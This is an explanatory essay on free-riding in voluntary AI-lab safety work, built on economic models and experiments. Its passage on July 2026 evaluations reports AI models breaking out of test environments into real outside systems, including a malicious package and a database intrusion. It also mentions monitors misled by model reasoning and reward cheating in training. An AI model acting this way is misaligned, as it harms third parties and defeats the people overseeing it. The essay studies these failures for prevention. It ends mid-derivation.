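# Collective action and free-riding in voluntary safety work inside AI labs

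## What voluntary safety work is and why it can be under-supplied

Voluntary safety work is any research, precaution, reporting or advocacy that lowers the risk from AI and that an employee of an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI) could omit without breaching assigned duties. Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ safety teams, but much of what makes their systems safer depends on people outside those teams, or on people inside them who do more than the job requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's aims in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, includes many goals that require people in many departments to coordinate.

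### Four kinds of voluntary work

One kind of voluntary safety work is research outside one's assignment. Suppose an engineer on a product team spends a few spare days trying to fool the software that monitors the company's AI models. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed one serious incident because the model's reasoning led the monitors to judge that nothing real was at stake. Staff found that weakness in an official investigation, but a colleague from another team who looked for another would be volunteering.

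Precautions in routine tasks are harder to notice. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. Whoever builds an environment can test it thoroughly or barely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and fix them. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. An owner who had run the same tests in March without being asked would have been taking a voluntary precaution.

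Reporting ranges from telling a manager about a flaw to telling an outsider. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access of employees. It encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Because staff are encouraged rather than required to do this, an employee with a vague worry can still keep it private.

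The last kind of voluntary safety work is signing joint statements, which is not part of anyone's job description. According to Anthropic, many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter by the end of August 2026 that called for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

Assigned safety work can look exactly like voluntary safety work from outside. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before it could return to its old work. Those engineers were doing safety work, but they were not volunteering. Whether work is voluntary depends on the task rather than the person, so a member of a safety team who works on an unassigned problem at the weekend is doing voluntary work. Voluntary tasks can also become required. After the April freeze, every repaired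 environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run, which made a precaution that had depended on the owner's conscience part of the job.

### Public goods and free-riding

Voluntary safety work mostly produces public goods. People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped to produce it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example. A loaf of bread is a private good, since the baker can refuse to hand it over and only one person can eat it. A club good falls between the two because many people can use it at once, but its owner can exclude outsiders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives satellite networks as an example. A monitoring tool that a lab keeps to itself is a public good among its own staff and a club good in relation to rival labs.

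Since nobody can withhold a public good from those who did nothing for it, a person can want the good and still leave others to bear its cost. This is free-riding, and it takes no malice. Suppose that a day of extra checking costs an engineer 1 unit of inconvenience and cuts the chance of a harmful accident by one percentage point. If avoiding the accident is worth 20 units to each of 50 colleagues, the engineer included, then the check is worth 0.2 units to each of them and 10 units to the group. The group gains ten times what the day costs. The engineer, counting only a personal share, loses 0.8. (An engineer who cared about the other 49 as much as about herself would count all 10 units and do the check, so a good deal turns on what people value.)

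In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzed the same problem for teams of programmers and system administrators. Each person contributes effort at a cost of c per unit and receives a value v if the system works. The probability that it works, P, rises with total effort X, but each further unit adds less than the one before. A person who considers only their own benefit stops adding effort when v × P′(X) = c, where P′(X) is the increase in P from one more unit of effort. For a group of n identical people, the best total effort is where n × v × P′(X) = c. Because n appears only in the group's condition, total voluntary effort stays the same as the group grows while the best total rises, so each new hire widens the shortfall.

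### The misconfigured evaluations of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during safety testing. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve secret information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, as Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

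One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

Nobody did the dull work of checking every path to the internet before the evaluations began. Anthropic listed that check first among the measures that might have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a closer reading of transcripts and network logs. Neither firm knew about the open connection until late July, when Anthropic began searching its records. It did so because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

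This account does not show that anybody was free-riding. Anthropic has not said whose task the check was, and it chose to treat the fault as its own without assigning blame. Each of the two firms may have assumed that the other had done the check, but that is a guess. The case is better evidence of how long a precaution can be missing before anyone notices.

It also shows who would have shared the benefit. The evaluation team would have kept its tests running, and the company would have avoided a pause in external cyber evaluations and weeks of stoppage in some of its riskier training. Other labs have a stake too, because they can learn from each other's failures. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other labs to review their own records. The three organisations and the owners of the 15 systems also had a stake, though they had no part in the tests. Blomquist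 and colleagues note that a good can be public at several levels at once, and that companies may under-provide AI safety because they pay its whole cost but cannot capture all of its benefit. An employee therefore faces the same problem at two levels, among colleagues and between the company and the rest of the world. Even if all employees did exactly as much safety work as their employer wanted, that might be too little for everyone else.

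### Why this public good is harder than most

Successful safety work often leaves no visible result. Of the 141,006 evaluation runs in Anthropic's first search, six involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A colleague who had closed the connection in advance would have prevented all six, but the test results would have looked ordinary and no one would have known to thank her. Neglect is just as hard to see. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. The Next Web reported another lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*: classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months.

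The other difficulty is that nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Anthropic's July search looked exhaustive, but in August the company found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing further of similar severity. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but it later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pressed on. So the staff could not have known in July how many more hours of searching were worth doing, or whether to put the time into network configuration or training instead. Anthropic also admits that its large security effort in the spring, with 150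 reassigned engineers, missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company describes the whole field as "unsettled science", which seems fair on this record.

### How separate contributions add up

How severe the under-supply is depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed contributions add up, and described two alternatives: a weakest-link rule, under which the group gets only what the smallest contribution provides, and a best-shot rule, under which it gets what the largest provides. Later work often adds a threshold, a total that contributions must reach before the good exists.

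When people read transcripts for odd behaviour, the result depends roughly on the total hours they all put in. In Varian's model of this case, the person who values the result most relative to the effort it would take them does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. That may well be the wrong person for the job, since a worried researcher with little experience of network logs could spend a week on what a less worried infrastructure engineer would finish in a day.

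A joint letter is nearer to a threshold. Ten signatures may have no effect where five hundred would oblige management to answer, and no one can say beforehand what number between them would be enough. Thresholds can also be combined with the other rules. The experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021) set one threshold for the group's total and, for comparison, one that depended on the lowest contributor.

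Keeping test environments sealed follows the weakest-link rule, because one open connection undoes the care that went into all the others. Hirshleifer found under-supply much milder here than when the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, because one person's slacking worsens the result for everybody and nobody can free-ride on others' care. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful colleague, so a group can settle at any common level of care, including none. Where people differ in how burdensome they find care, Varian showed that reliability falls as the group grows, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome.

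Research outside one's assignment is often best-shot work. If one person finds a reliable way to detect cheating in training, everyone can use it, and the second-best method adds little. Hirshleifer expected under-supply to be worst for this kind of work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory, finding the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. However, their participants moved in sequence. Varian's analysis implies that a weakest-link group reaches its best outcome when people can see what earlier movers did, but may not when no one can see what others do. Since most precautions in an AI lab are unseen, the experiments probably understate the risk that weakest-link work will be under-supplied.

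A lab can change the rule by which its safety efforts combine. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can halt a run. If any one of these layers can stop an intrusion, the outcome depends on the strongest. This is safer, but it also gives the people responsible for each layer a reason to rely on the others.

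### What looks like free-riding and is not

People may leave a safety check undone for several reasons, including doubt about the risk. At Anthropic, human reviewers in some cases dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If the reviewers sincerely believed the environments were sound, they were mistaken, but they were not leaving work they valued to somebody else. The company has not said why they dismissed the warnings, and the evidence would look the same whether they made an honest error or wanted to get through the queue.

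Others lack time. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do with each one they flagged. Others lack permission to speak. Employees of AI labs hold confidential information, and Anthropic's agreement with METR had to allow staff to share it. Someone who kept quiet before such an agreement may simply have been keeping a promise of confidentiality.

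We can get a fair idea of why someone isn't doing voluntary safety work by asking what would change their behaviour. Evidence would persuade someone who has doubts, a free afternoon would help someone who is overworked, and someone bound by confidentiality would speak if released from it. A free-rider already has the evidence, the time and the permission to speak, but still waits for somebody else to act. Lack of time is the hardest reason to distinguish from free-riding, because "no time" often means that something else came first. It helps to ask whether the person would have found the afternoon if they had known that no colleague would.

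### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for who contributes and who does not. The most pessimistic is that free-riding is the default, because each person's share of the benefit is too small to justify their time and effort. The second is that people contribute when they think their own effort might decide whether the public good is produced at all. The third is that people contribute when they expect their colleagues to, and hold back otherwise. The fourth is that people do safety work for what they gain from it, such as reputation, skills, career prospects or satisfaction, and the public benefit is a by-product.

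These accounts differ on four questions. Do people contribute less when no one can see their work? Does uncertainty about how much work is enough raise or lower effort? How much difference can employees make, and do they estimate it accurately? When an employer introduces rewards, penalties or assigned duties, does the amount of safety work increase, or do people stop doing what they used to do voluntarily?

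## The case that free-riding is the default

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Social scientists in the early 1960s commonly assumed the opposite, expecting workers who wanted higher wages to form unions and farmers who wanted price supports to form lobbies. In a large group, Olson thought, self-interested people will not work for a common goal unless somebody forces them to contribute or offers them something extra. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It implies that every employee of an AI lab could want safer systems and the voluntary work would still go undone until someone changed what each person gains or loses by doing it.

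### Why large groups fail

Olson argued that providing a public good alone is worthwhile for one member of a group when F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the fraction of that value the member gets, and C is the cost of providing the good. For the engineer's day of extra checking, C was 1 unit and F × V was only 0.2.

Larger groups do worse for three reasons. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit. A handful of members are less likely to gain enough between them to justify doing the work themselves. Organising also takes more effort, because there are more people to find and bargain with before anyone produces anything.

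Small groups sometimes avoid free-riding, because one member may gain enough to do all the work alone, or the members may be few enough to notice who is contributing and respond. Five engineers who share a set of training environments would probably soon notice if one of them never tested hers. Olson called a group "latent" when it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member helps, which is the situation of most people in a big lab. He illustrated the effect of group size with an overcrowded meeting. Everyone wants a sound decision, but each person knows that their own preparation will hardly affect it, so they study the issues less carefully than they would if they were deciding alone.

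Olson considered two objections. The first is that a rational member will contribute for fear that the others would otherwise stop too. He answered that in a large organisation, losing one contributor does not noticeably increase anyone else's burden, so it gives nobody a reason to leave. The second is that people are loyal to causes as well as to their own interests. Olson answered that states provide law and order and can also draw on patriotism, probably the strongest non-economic loyalty of modern times, yet every major state in modern history has had to tax because it could not fund itself through voluntary contributions.

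That is a good argument about large, permanent sacrifices. It is weaker when the sacrifice is small, and a lab might need only an afternoon a month from each engineer.

In Olson's account, a latent group needs a selective incentive to act, meaning a reward that goes only to people who contribute or a penalty that falls only on those who don't. The incentive has to be worth more to each person than what they give up by contributing. A promotion that depends on safety work could be enough, and so could a rule that stops a team from launching its product until it has finished its checks.

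Olson wrote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious groups, and he counted a corporation's shareholders, rather than its employees, as its members. Some people join AI labs because they fear what AI could do to the world, and they resemble donors to a charity more than farmers who want a subsidy. The theory better fits colleagues who work at the lab mainly because it is a good job.

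### The linear public-goods game

Economists have since reduced the problem to a game that people can play for money in a laboratory. Each of n players receives y tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Player i's payoff is

y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where gᵢ is the number of tokens that player i contributes and a is what every player receives for each token that anyone contributes. The game poses a public-goods problem when a is less than 1 but n × a is greater than 1. A token in the project then returns more than one token to the group and less than one to the person who gave it.

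Suppose that a lab has 100 staff, and that an hour of safety work costs the person who does it 1 unit and is worth 0.03 to each of the 100. The hour returns 3 units to the group and 0.03 to the contributor, who ends up 0.97 worse off. If everyone puts in an hour, each person receives 3 units and is 2 units better off than if nobody had. But somebody who keeps their hour while the other 99 work receives 2.97 and pays nothing. Keeping the hour saves 0.97 whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and if everyone follows it the total is zero. (Varian's model predicted that at least one person would do some work, because there the first units of effort were the most productive. In the linear game every hour is worth the same.)

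The prediction depends on how much people care about one another. Suppose the contributor values each colleague's gain at some fraction w of her own. The hour is then worth 0.03 + 2.97w to her, which is more than she gives up once w is above about one-third. That is a lot of concern to expect for people in a department she never visits. But if the same hour also brought 0.03 units to each of a million people outside the lab, she would need to value each of their gains at only about one thirty-thousandth of her own. The case for expecting free-riding is therefore much stronger for work that mainly saves the company trouble than for work that might prevent a disaster, unless people doubt that their hour would make any difference to the disaster.

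### What people do when they play it

People in public goods experiments do contribute, at least at first. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's 1993 survey of these experiments, describes a typical one. Four students each receive $5 and secretly put some of it in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. Each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing. Contributions generally total between 40 and 60 per cent of the money available. Some students give everything, some give nothing, and others give part of their money.

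This is the main objection to the zero contribution thesis, and it refutes the thesis in its literal form. Defenders reply that contributions fall when people play repeatedly. In three repeated experiments that Ledyard tabulated, contributions fell from 50, 68 and 51 per cent in the first round to 9, 8 and 19 per cent in the last. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. If labs followed the same pattern, many people would volunteer in the weeks after an incident, but few would a year later.

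Fehr and Gächter then tested whether a selective incentive could stop the decline. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round everyone received 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so each member would earn 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which, after seeing what each member had given, they could pay to reduce another member's earnings. Each punishment point cut that member's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Some participants kept the same three partners throughout each set of ten rounds, while others met new ones every round.

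| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fixed partners, 53 per cent of participants gave nothing when they could not punish each other, and 82.5 per cent gave everything when they could. Contributions shifted as soon as the rule changed, whichever rule came first. Participants mostly punished people who had given less than the rest of the group. With fixed partners, 89 per cent of those punished for holding something back gave more in the next round.

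This supports Olson's main point, since the same people behaved quite differently once they could be punished for free-riding. But it also counts against his assumption that people are selfish. Punishing someone cost the punisher tokens and brought no material benefit, especially when partners changed each round. Selfish players would therefore never have punished anyone, and nobody would have feared punishment. Evidently, many participants were willing to pay to make others do their share.

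Peer punishment made groups poorer in the early rounds, when people punished often and contributions had not yet risen. By the last round, groups with fixed partners were earning about 20 per cent more than without punishment, and groups of strangers about 10 per cent more. Punishment also requires people to know who gave what. The experiment's software displayed every contribution, whereas a colleague who skips a check on a test environment usually leaves no visible sign. But in two extra sessions reported in an earlier version of the paper (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), participants who could see each person's contribution but could not punish gave no more than usual.

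How strongly the decline supports the pessimists depends on its cause. Ledyard suggested that newcomers who do not understand the game may pick a number near the middle, in which case later rounds show what people want once they understand it. The evidence for this was mixed, since experienced players gave less in some studies and about the same in others. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) instead attributes the decline to people who give more when others do, but prefer to give slightly less than others. The decline also does not always occur. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave players new, randomly chosen values after every round and saw more free-riding than usual but very little decline.

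Two of Ledyard's findings bear directly on labs. First, one study found that contributions did not decline with repetition in groups of 40 and 100, which are closer to the size of a lab's departments than groups of four are. (The experiment in which contributions fell from 68 to 8 per cent also had a nominal group of 100, but that group size involved deception.) Second, Ledyard judged communication to be one of the strongest and most reliable influences on contributions. In one experiment with groups of eight, 31 per cent contributed when they could not communicate and 71 per cent when they could. Colleagues in a lab talk every day, so experiments in which strangers cannot communicate probably overstate how much those colleagues free-ride.

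### Why a share in the company does not solve it

Unlike a group of strangers, a company can pay people to contribute. One popular way is to give staff a share in the results, so that what is good for the company is good for them. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explained why this cannot fully work. Border (2004), in notes on the proof also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the problem as how to pay team members who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort.

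The team does best when each member works until the last bit of effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs her. A self-interested member will work that much only if she receives everything her last bit of effort adds. If she receives 25 cents of each extra dollar of output, she will stop when producing another dollar's worth costs her 25 cents of effort. Every member must therefore receive the full extra dollar, but a team of four would need four dollars to do this and has only one. No division of the output, equal or unequal, gives everyone the right incentive at once.

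In a lab, each person's share of the benefit is very small. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and an engineer who owns 0.01 per cent of it can lower the chance that it loses all its value by one in ten thousand. Her precaution saves the shareholders an expected $100 million, of which her share is $10,000. If the precaution would take three months of evenings, she might reasonably decline, even though the company would gain by paying her $1 million to do it. A more ordinary precaution, which avoids an expected loss of $1 million, is worth $100 to her.

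Her shares gain nothing when she prevents harm to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for. If the same accident would also do $10 billion of uncompensated damage to other people, preventing that damage would add nothing to the value of her shares. The other owners are in the same position, so dividing the shares differently would not correct this. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik makes a similar argument about whole companies. He argues that companies that voluntarily paused their AI research would let others move ahead and still share in the benefits of safer development. He concludes that only enforceable regulation, which amounts to a selective incentive for companies, would stop the free-riding.

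Holmstrom's solution was to drop the requirement that the team divide everything it produces. An outside owner can promise the members the full proceeds if output reaches the best attainable level and keep the money if it falls short. Each member then knows that slacking would cost them their entire payment. He thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the scheme does not generally work when members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract instead, which punishes all but one member when the result is bad.

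Either contract would be hard to apply to safety work, because the owner has to judge from the result whether people were careful, and an accident-free year can come from care or luck. An all-or-nothing bonus for avoiding incidents would also give staff a reason not to report the ones they found.

### Why rewarding some tasks can starve others

An employer could reward each person's own contribution instead of the team's result. This works where the employer can measure that contribution. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed jobs that combine measurable tasks with unmeasurable ones, and found that strong rewards for the measurable tasks can leave the employer worse off than no reward.

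Imagine an engineer who builds training environments on a fixed salary. She likes the work enough to put in 40 hours a week, spending 32 of them building and 8 testing for ways a model could cheat. She has divided her time so that the last hour on each task seems equally worthwhile to her. Her manager can count finished environments but cannot see how well she tested them. If the company now pays a bonus worth $50 for each hour of building, each hour of testing costs her $50. She will move hours from testing to building until another hour of testing seems worth $50 more to her than another hour of building, so the company will get more environments and more hidden faults. She may do this without thinking of herself as careless.

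This result requires that the tasks compete for the same time and attention, and that the employee be willing to do some of each without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the example of teachers, who on a flat salary might give some time to encouraging curiosity and clear expression. Pay that depends on test scores encourages them to neglect these and teach what the tests cover. When the unmeasured part of a job matters enough, it can be best to pay no bonus for the measured part.

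Their argument is a problem for Olson's remedy as well as for product bonuses. A selective incentive has to reach only those who contribute, so the employer must be able to tell who they are. Suppose a lab rewards staff for each bug report they file and each environment they certify. Staff will do more of both, but they will take some of the time from safety work that nobody counts, such as reading a puzzling transcript to the end. The total amount of safety work could go up or down.

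Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested that an employer could give the measurable tasks to some people, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to people on fixed pay. A separate safety team on flat salaries fits that advice. But this does little for the precautions that only a product engineer can take, because they are part of the work the company rewards her for.

### Waiting for someone else's experiment

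Researchers who share their results also have a reason to wait for others to experiment first, because each learns as much from a colleague's experiment as from their own, without doing the work. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models people who repeatedly choose between a safe option and an uncertain one, and who can see what happens to everyone who tries the uncertain one. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) simplifies the problem by assuming that the uncertain option either produces an occasional breakthrough or never produces anything. In both models, people experiment less than would be best for the group.

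For example, ten researchers might wonder whether a new approach to detecting sabotage can work. They think it has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attempt has a 50% chance of success; otherwise, every attempt will fail. Each attempt takes one person a week, and a working method would save each of the ten researchers eight weeks.

The first attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, so it is worth two weeks to the researcher who makes it. After one failure the approach looks less promising, so the next attempt is worth about 1.3 weeks. After two failures another attempt is worth 0.8 weeks, which is less than the time it takes, and a researcher who counts only her own benefit gives up. Each attempt is worth ten times as much to the group, which should continue until six attempts have failed. The difference matters most if the approach is sound, because two attempts would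 both fail a quarter of the time, while six would all fail about once in 64.

The example also shows why even the first two attempts may be delayed. Someone working alone would find either one worth making. But a researcher who expects a colleague to try next week can save a week of work by waiting, and would get the answer only slightly later. All ten may reason this way. In the equilibria that Keller, Rady and Cripps studied, a group gives up at the same point as one person working alone, however many people stand to benefit.

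Sharing has a compensating advantage, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect. A promising early result may lead others to run experiments, and the person who produced it will learn from those too. She therefore has a reason to try something that would not be worthwhile if she worked alone. The effect reduces the shortfall but does not remove it, and it disappears in the simpler model, where the first breakthrough leaves others with nothing further to discover.

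Some safety research is of that simpler kind. Once one lab has found that a model can escape a certain type of test environment, other labs know what to look for. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. This is what the free-riding model predicts, though there is no evidence that Anthropic was waiting for another lab to go first.

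## The case that people contribute when they might make the difference

In the linear game, the return on an hour of safety work does not depend on what colleagues do. When an effort has a threshold, as a joint letter does, one signature can determine whether management has to respond. Someone who thinks her signature could be the decisive one has a reason to contribute that doesn't exist in the linear game.

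### The game with a known threshold

*Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyzes a game in which each of n people decides whether to contribute a fixed amount c. If at least k people contribute, everyone receives a benefit worth v, including those who gave nothing. If fewer do, nobody receives the benefit and, in the basic version, the contributors still lose c. Everyone knows k, the provision threshold.

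A person deciding whether to contribute does not know what the others will do, but there are only three possibilities. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, sets out what she receives in each:

| | Lost cause: fewer than k − 1 others contribute | Pivotal: exactly k − 1 others contribute | Redundant: k or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| She contributes | −c | v − c | v − c |
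| She does not | 0 | 0 | v |

Contributing leaves her better off only when she is pivotal. Otherwise she pays c and changes nothing. Suppose the three cases have probabilities L, P and R, which add up to 1. If she contributes, she always pays c and receives v unless the cause is lost, so she can expect (P + R) × v − c. If she does not, she can expect R × v. Contributing is at least as good when

P × v ≥ c, or P ≥ c/v.

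A person who cares only about her own payoff contributes if her chance of being pivotal is at least the time required divided by the value of the result to her, measured in time. If contributing takes a day and the result is worth ten days to her, she needs at least a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome. She has little reason to join an effort that is nearly certain to succeed or nearly hopeless, because her contribution is unlikely to change the result.

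Unlike the linear game, this one has no dominant strategy, because the best choice depends on what the others do. It has several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no one could do better by changing only her own choice. When the threshold is above one, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, since a lone contributor would give up c without reaching the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that the efficient outcome, in which exactly k people contribute, is always an equilibrium. Any of the k who dropped out would keep c but lose v, and anyone who joined them would give up c and gain nothing.

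The difficulty is settling who the k people will be. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* gives the example of a boss who emails all his staff to ask for exactly two union representatives. Everyone wants the posts filled, but volunteering is pointless if nobody else comes forward or if two others do.

Talking can solve this. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) had small groups play a threshold game with real money. The groups that could talk beforehand worked out how many contributors they needed and named them, and all of these groups succeeded. Groups that could not talk fell short 35 per cent of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed. The researchers suggested that naming people works because each of them knows that the result depends on her and that the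 others named are in the same position. Being able to make promises may also help. Either way, a manager who needs three people to check test environments would probably do better to ask three by name than to appeal to the whole department.

### A letter that needs 40 signatures

Many joint efforts begin without a list of names. Suppose that a lab has 200 employees and that management will respond to a letter only if 40 of them sign it. An employee is pivotal if exactly 39 of her 199 colleagues sign. If each colleague signs with probability p, independently of the others, the general formula in Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, gives her chance of being pivotal as

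C(199, 39) × p³⁹ × (1 − p)¹⁶⁰

where C(199, 39) is the number of ways to choose 39 people from 199.

| Probability that each colleague signs | Signatures she can expect from colleagues | Her chance of being pivotal | Signing pays if v is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 20 | about 0.00002 | about 50,000c |
| 0.2 | about 40 | about 0.07 | about 14c |
| 0.3 | about 60 | about 0.0003 | about 3,700c |

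Suppose an employee finds signing as burdensome as an hour's work. If she expects about 40 colleagues to sign, she should sign too as long as the result is worth at least 14 hours of work to her. If she expects about 20, the result would have to be worth at least 25 years of full-time work.

The example also has several equilibria. Suppose the result is worth 20c to each employee, so that signing is worthwhile when the chance of being pivotal is at least 0.05. If each employee signs with a probability of about 22 per cent, that chance is 0.05 and nobody has a reason to change. The letter then reaches 40 signatures nearly four times in five. The chance is also 0.05 if each employee signs with a probability of about 17 per cent, but this equilibrium is unstable. If staff become slightly keener, each signature is more likely to be decisive and more people want to sign, whereas a slight drop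 in keenness has the opposite effect and support falls until nobody signs.

Nöldeke and Peña describe the same pattern for the game in general. When contributing is a small enough burden, there is a stable equilibrium in which people often contribute, an unstable one in which they contribute less often, and a stable one in which nobody contributes. Two labs whose staff cared equally about safety could therefore end up with 44 signatures at one and none at the other. If the result is worth less than about 14c to each employee, signing is never worthwhile for her, however many colleagues she expects to join her.

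### What refunds change

An organiser can reduce the risk of contributing by promising to return contributions if the effort fails. She can't return hours of work, but she can easily return signatures if she collects them in private and sends the letter only when she has 40. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunds leave the efficient equilibrium in place. They also found that each equilibrium without refunds in which people contribute with some probability, rather than for certain, has a counterpart with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

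With a refund, an employee who signs pays c only if at least 39 colleagues sign too. Signing then pays when P × v ≥ (P + R) × c, which is the same as

P/(P + R) ≥ c/v.

The left-hand side is her chance of being pivotal, given that at least 39 colleagues sign. If each colleague signs with probability 0.1, the letter will almost certainly fail, but if at least 39 do sign, there is a better than even chance that exactly 39 did. Signing is therefore worthwhile if she values the result at about 1.8c or more, compared with 50,000c without the refund. If each colleague signs with probability 0.3, the letter will almost certainly succeed without her, so the refund hardly ever applies and v must still be at least about 3,700c.

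A refund therefore encourages people who fear the effort will fail, but not those who expect it to succeed. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, predicted that money-back guarantees would fail because people who expect a guarantee to attract enough contributors can safely keep their own money. In three experiments, groups with a guarantee did no better than groups without one, while requiring everyone to pay a fair share if the effort succeeded raised contributions significantly. Participants' stated expectations of each other only partly supported the predicted reason for the guarantee's failure.

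Refunds worked somewhat better outside the laboratory. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a new university research centre. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each to complete the funding for a $3,000 computer. Promising to return the money if the group missed its target raised total giving by about 20 per cent, through larger gifts rather than more donors.

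Donations depended far more on how much of the money the centre said it already had. When that share was 67 per cent instead of 10 per cent, more than twice as many households gave, and total donations rose from $581 to $3,260. This fits the idea that people give more readily when a target is within reach. However, the two groups with the smallest gap to fill, $1,000, each gave well over that amount, and the letter had promised to spend any surplus on the centre's other needs. Those donors may have given without thinking that the computer depended on them.

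A threshold doesn't by itself get people to coordinate, either. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, added thresholds to an ordinary public-goods game that people played once. Groups often failed to coordinate. Thresholds the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often reduced efficiency, with or without generous refunds. A manager who promised to act only if 40 people signed might get fewer signatures than one who promised to read whatever arrived.

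### When one volunteer is enough

Some safety work needs only one person (k = 1). Suppose several employees have seen the same strange transcript and any of them could report it. Each would rather report it than have nobody do so, but would most like somebody else to report it. Diekmann (1985) studied this kind of problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

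If the employees cannot agree on who will report, each has to weigh a certain v − c from reporting against the chance of getting v for nothing. If each of n employees reports with probability p, the chance that none of a given person's colleagues does so is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. She is indifferent when that chance equals c/v, which gives

p = 1 − (c/v)^(1/(n − 1)).

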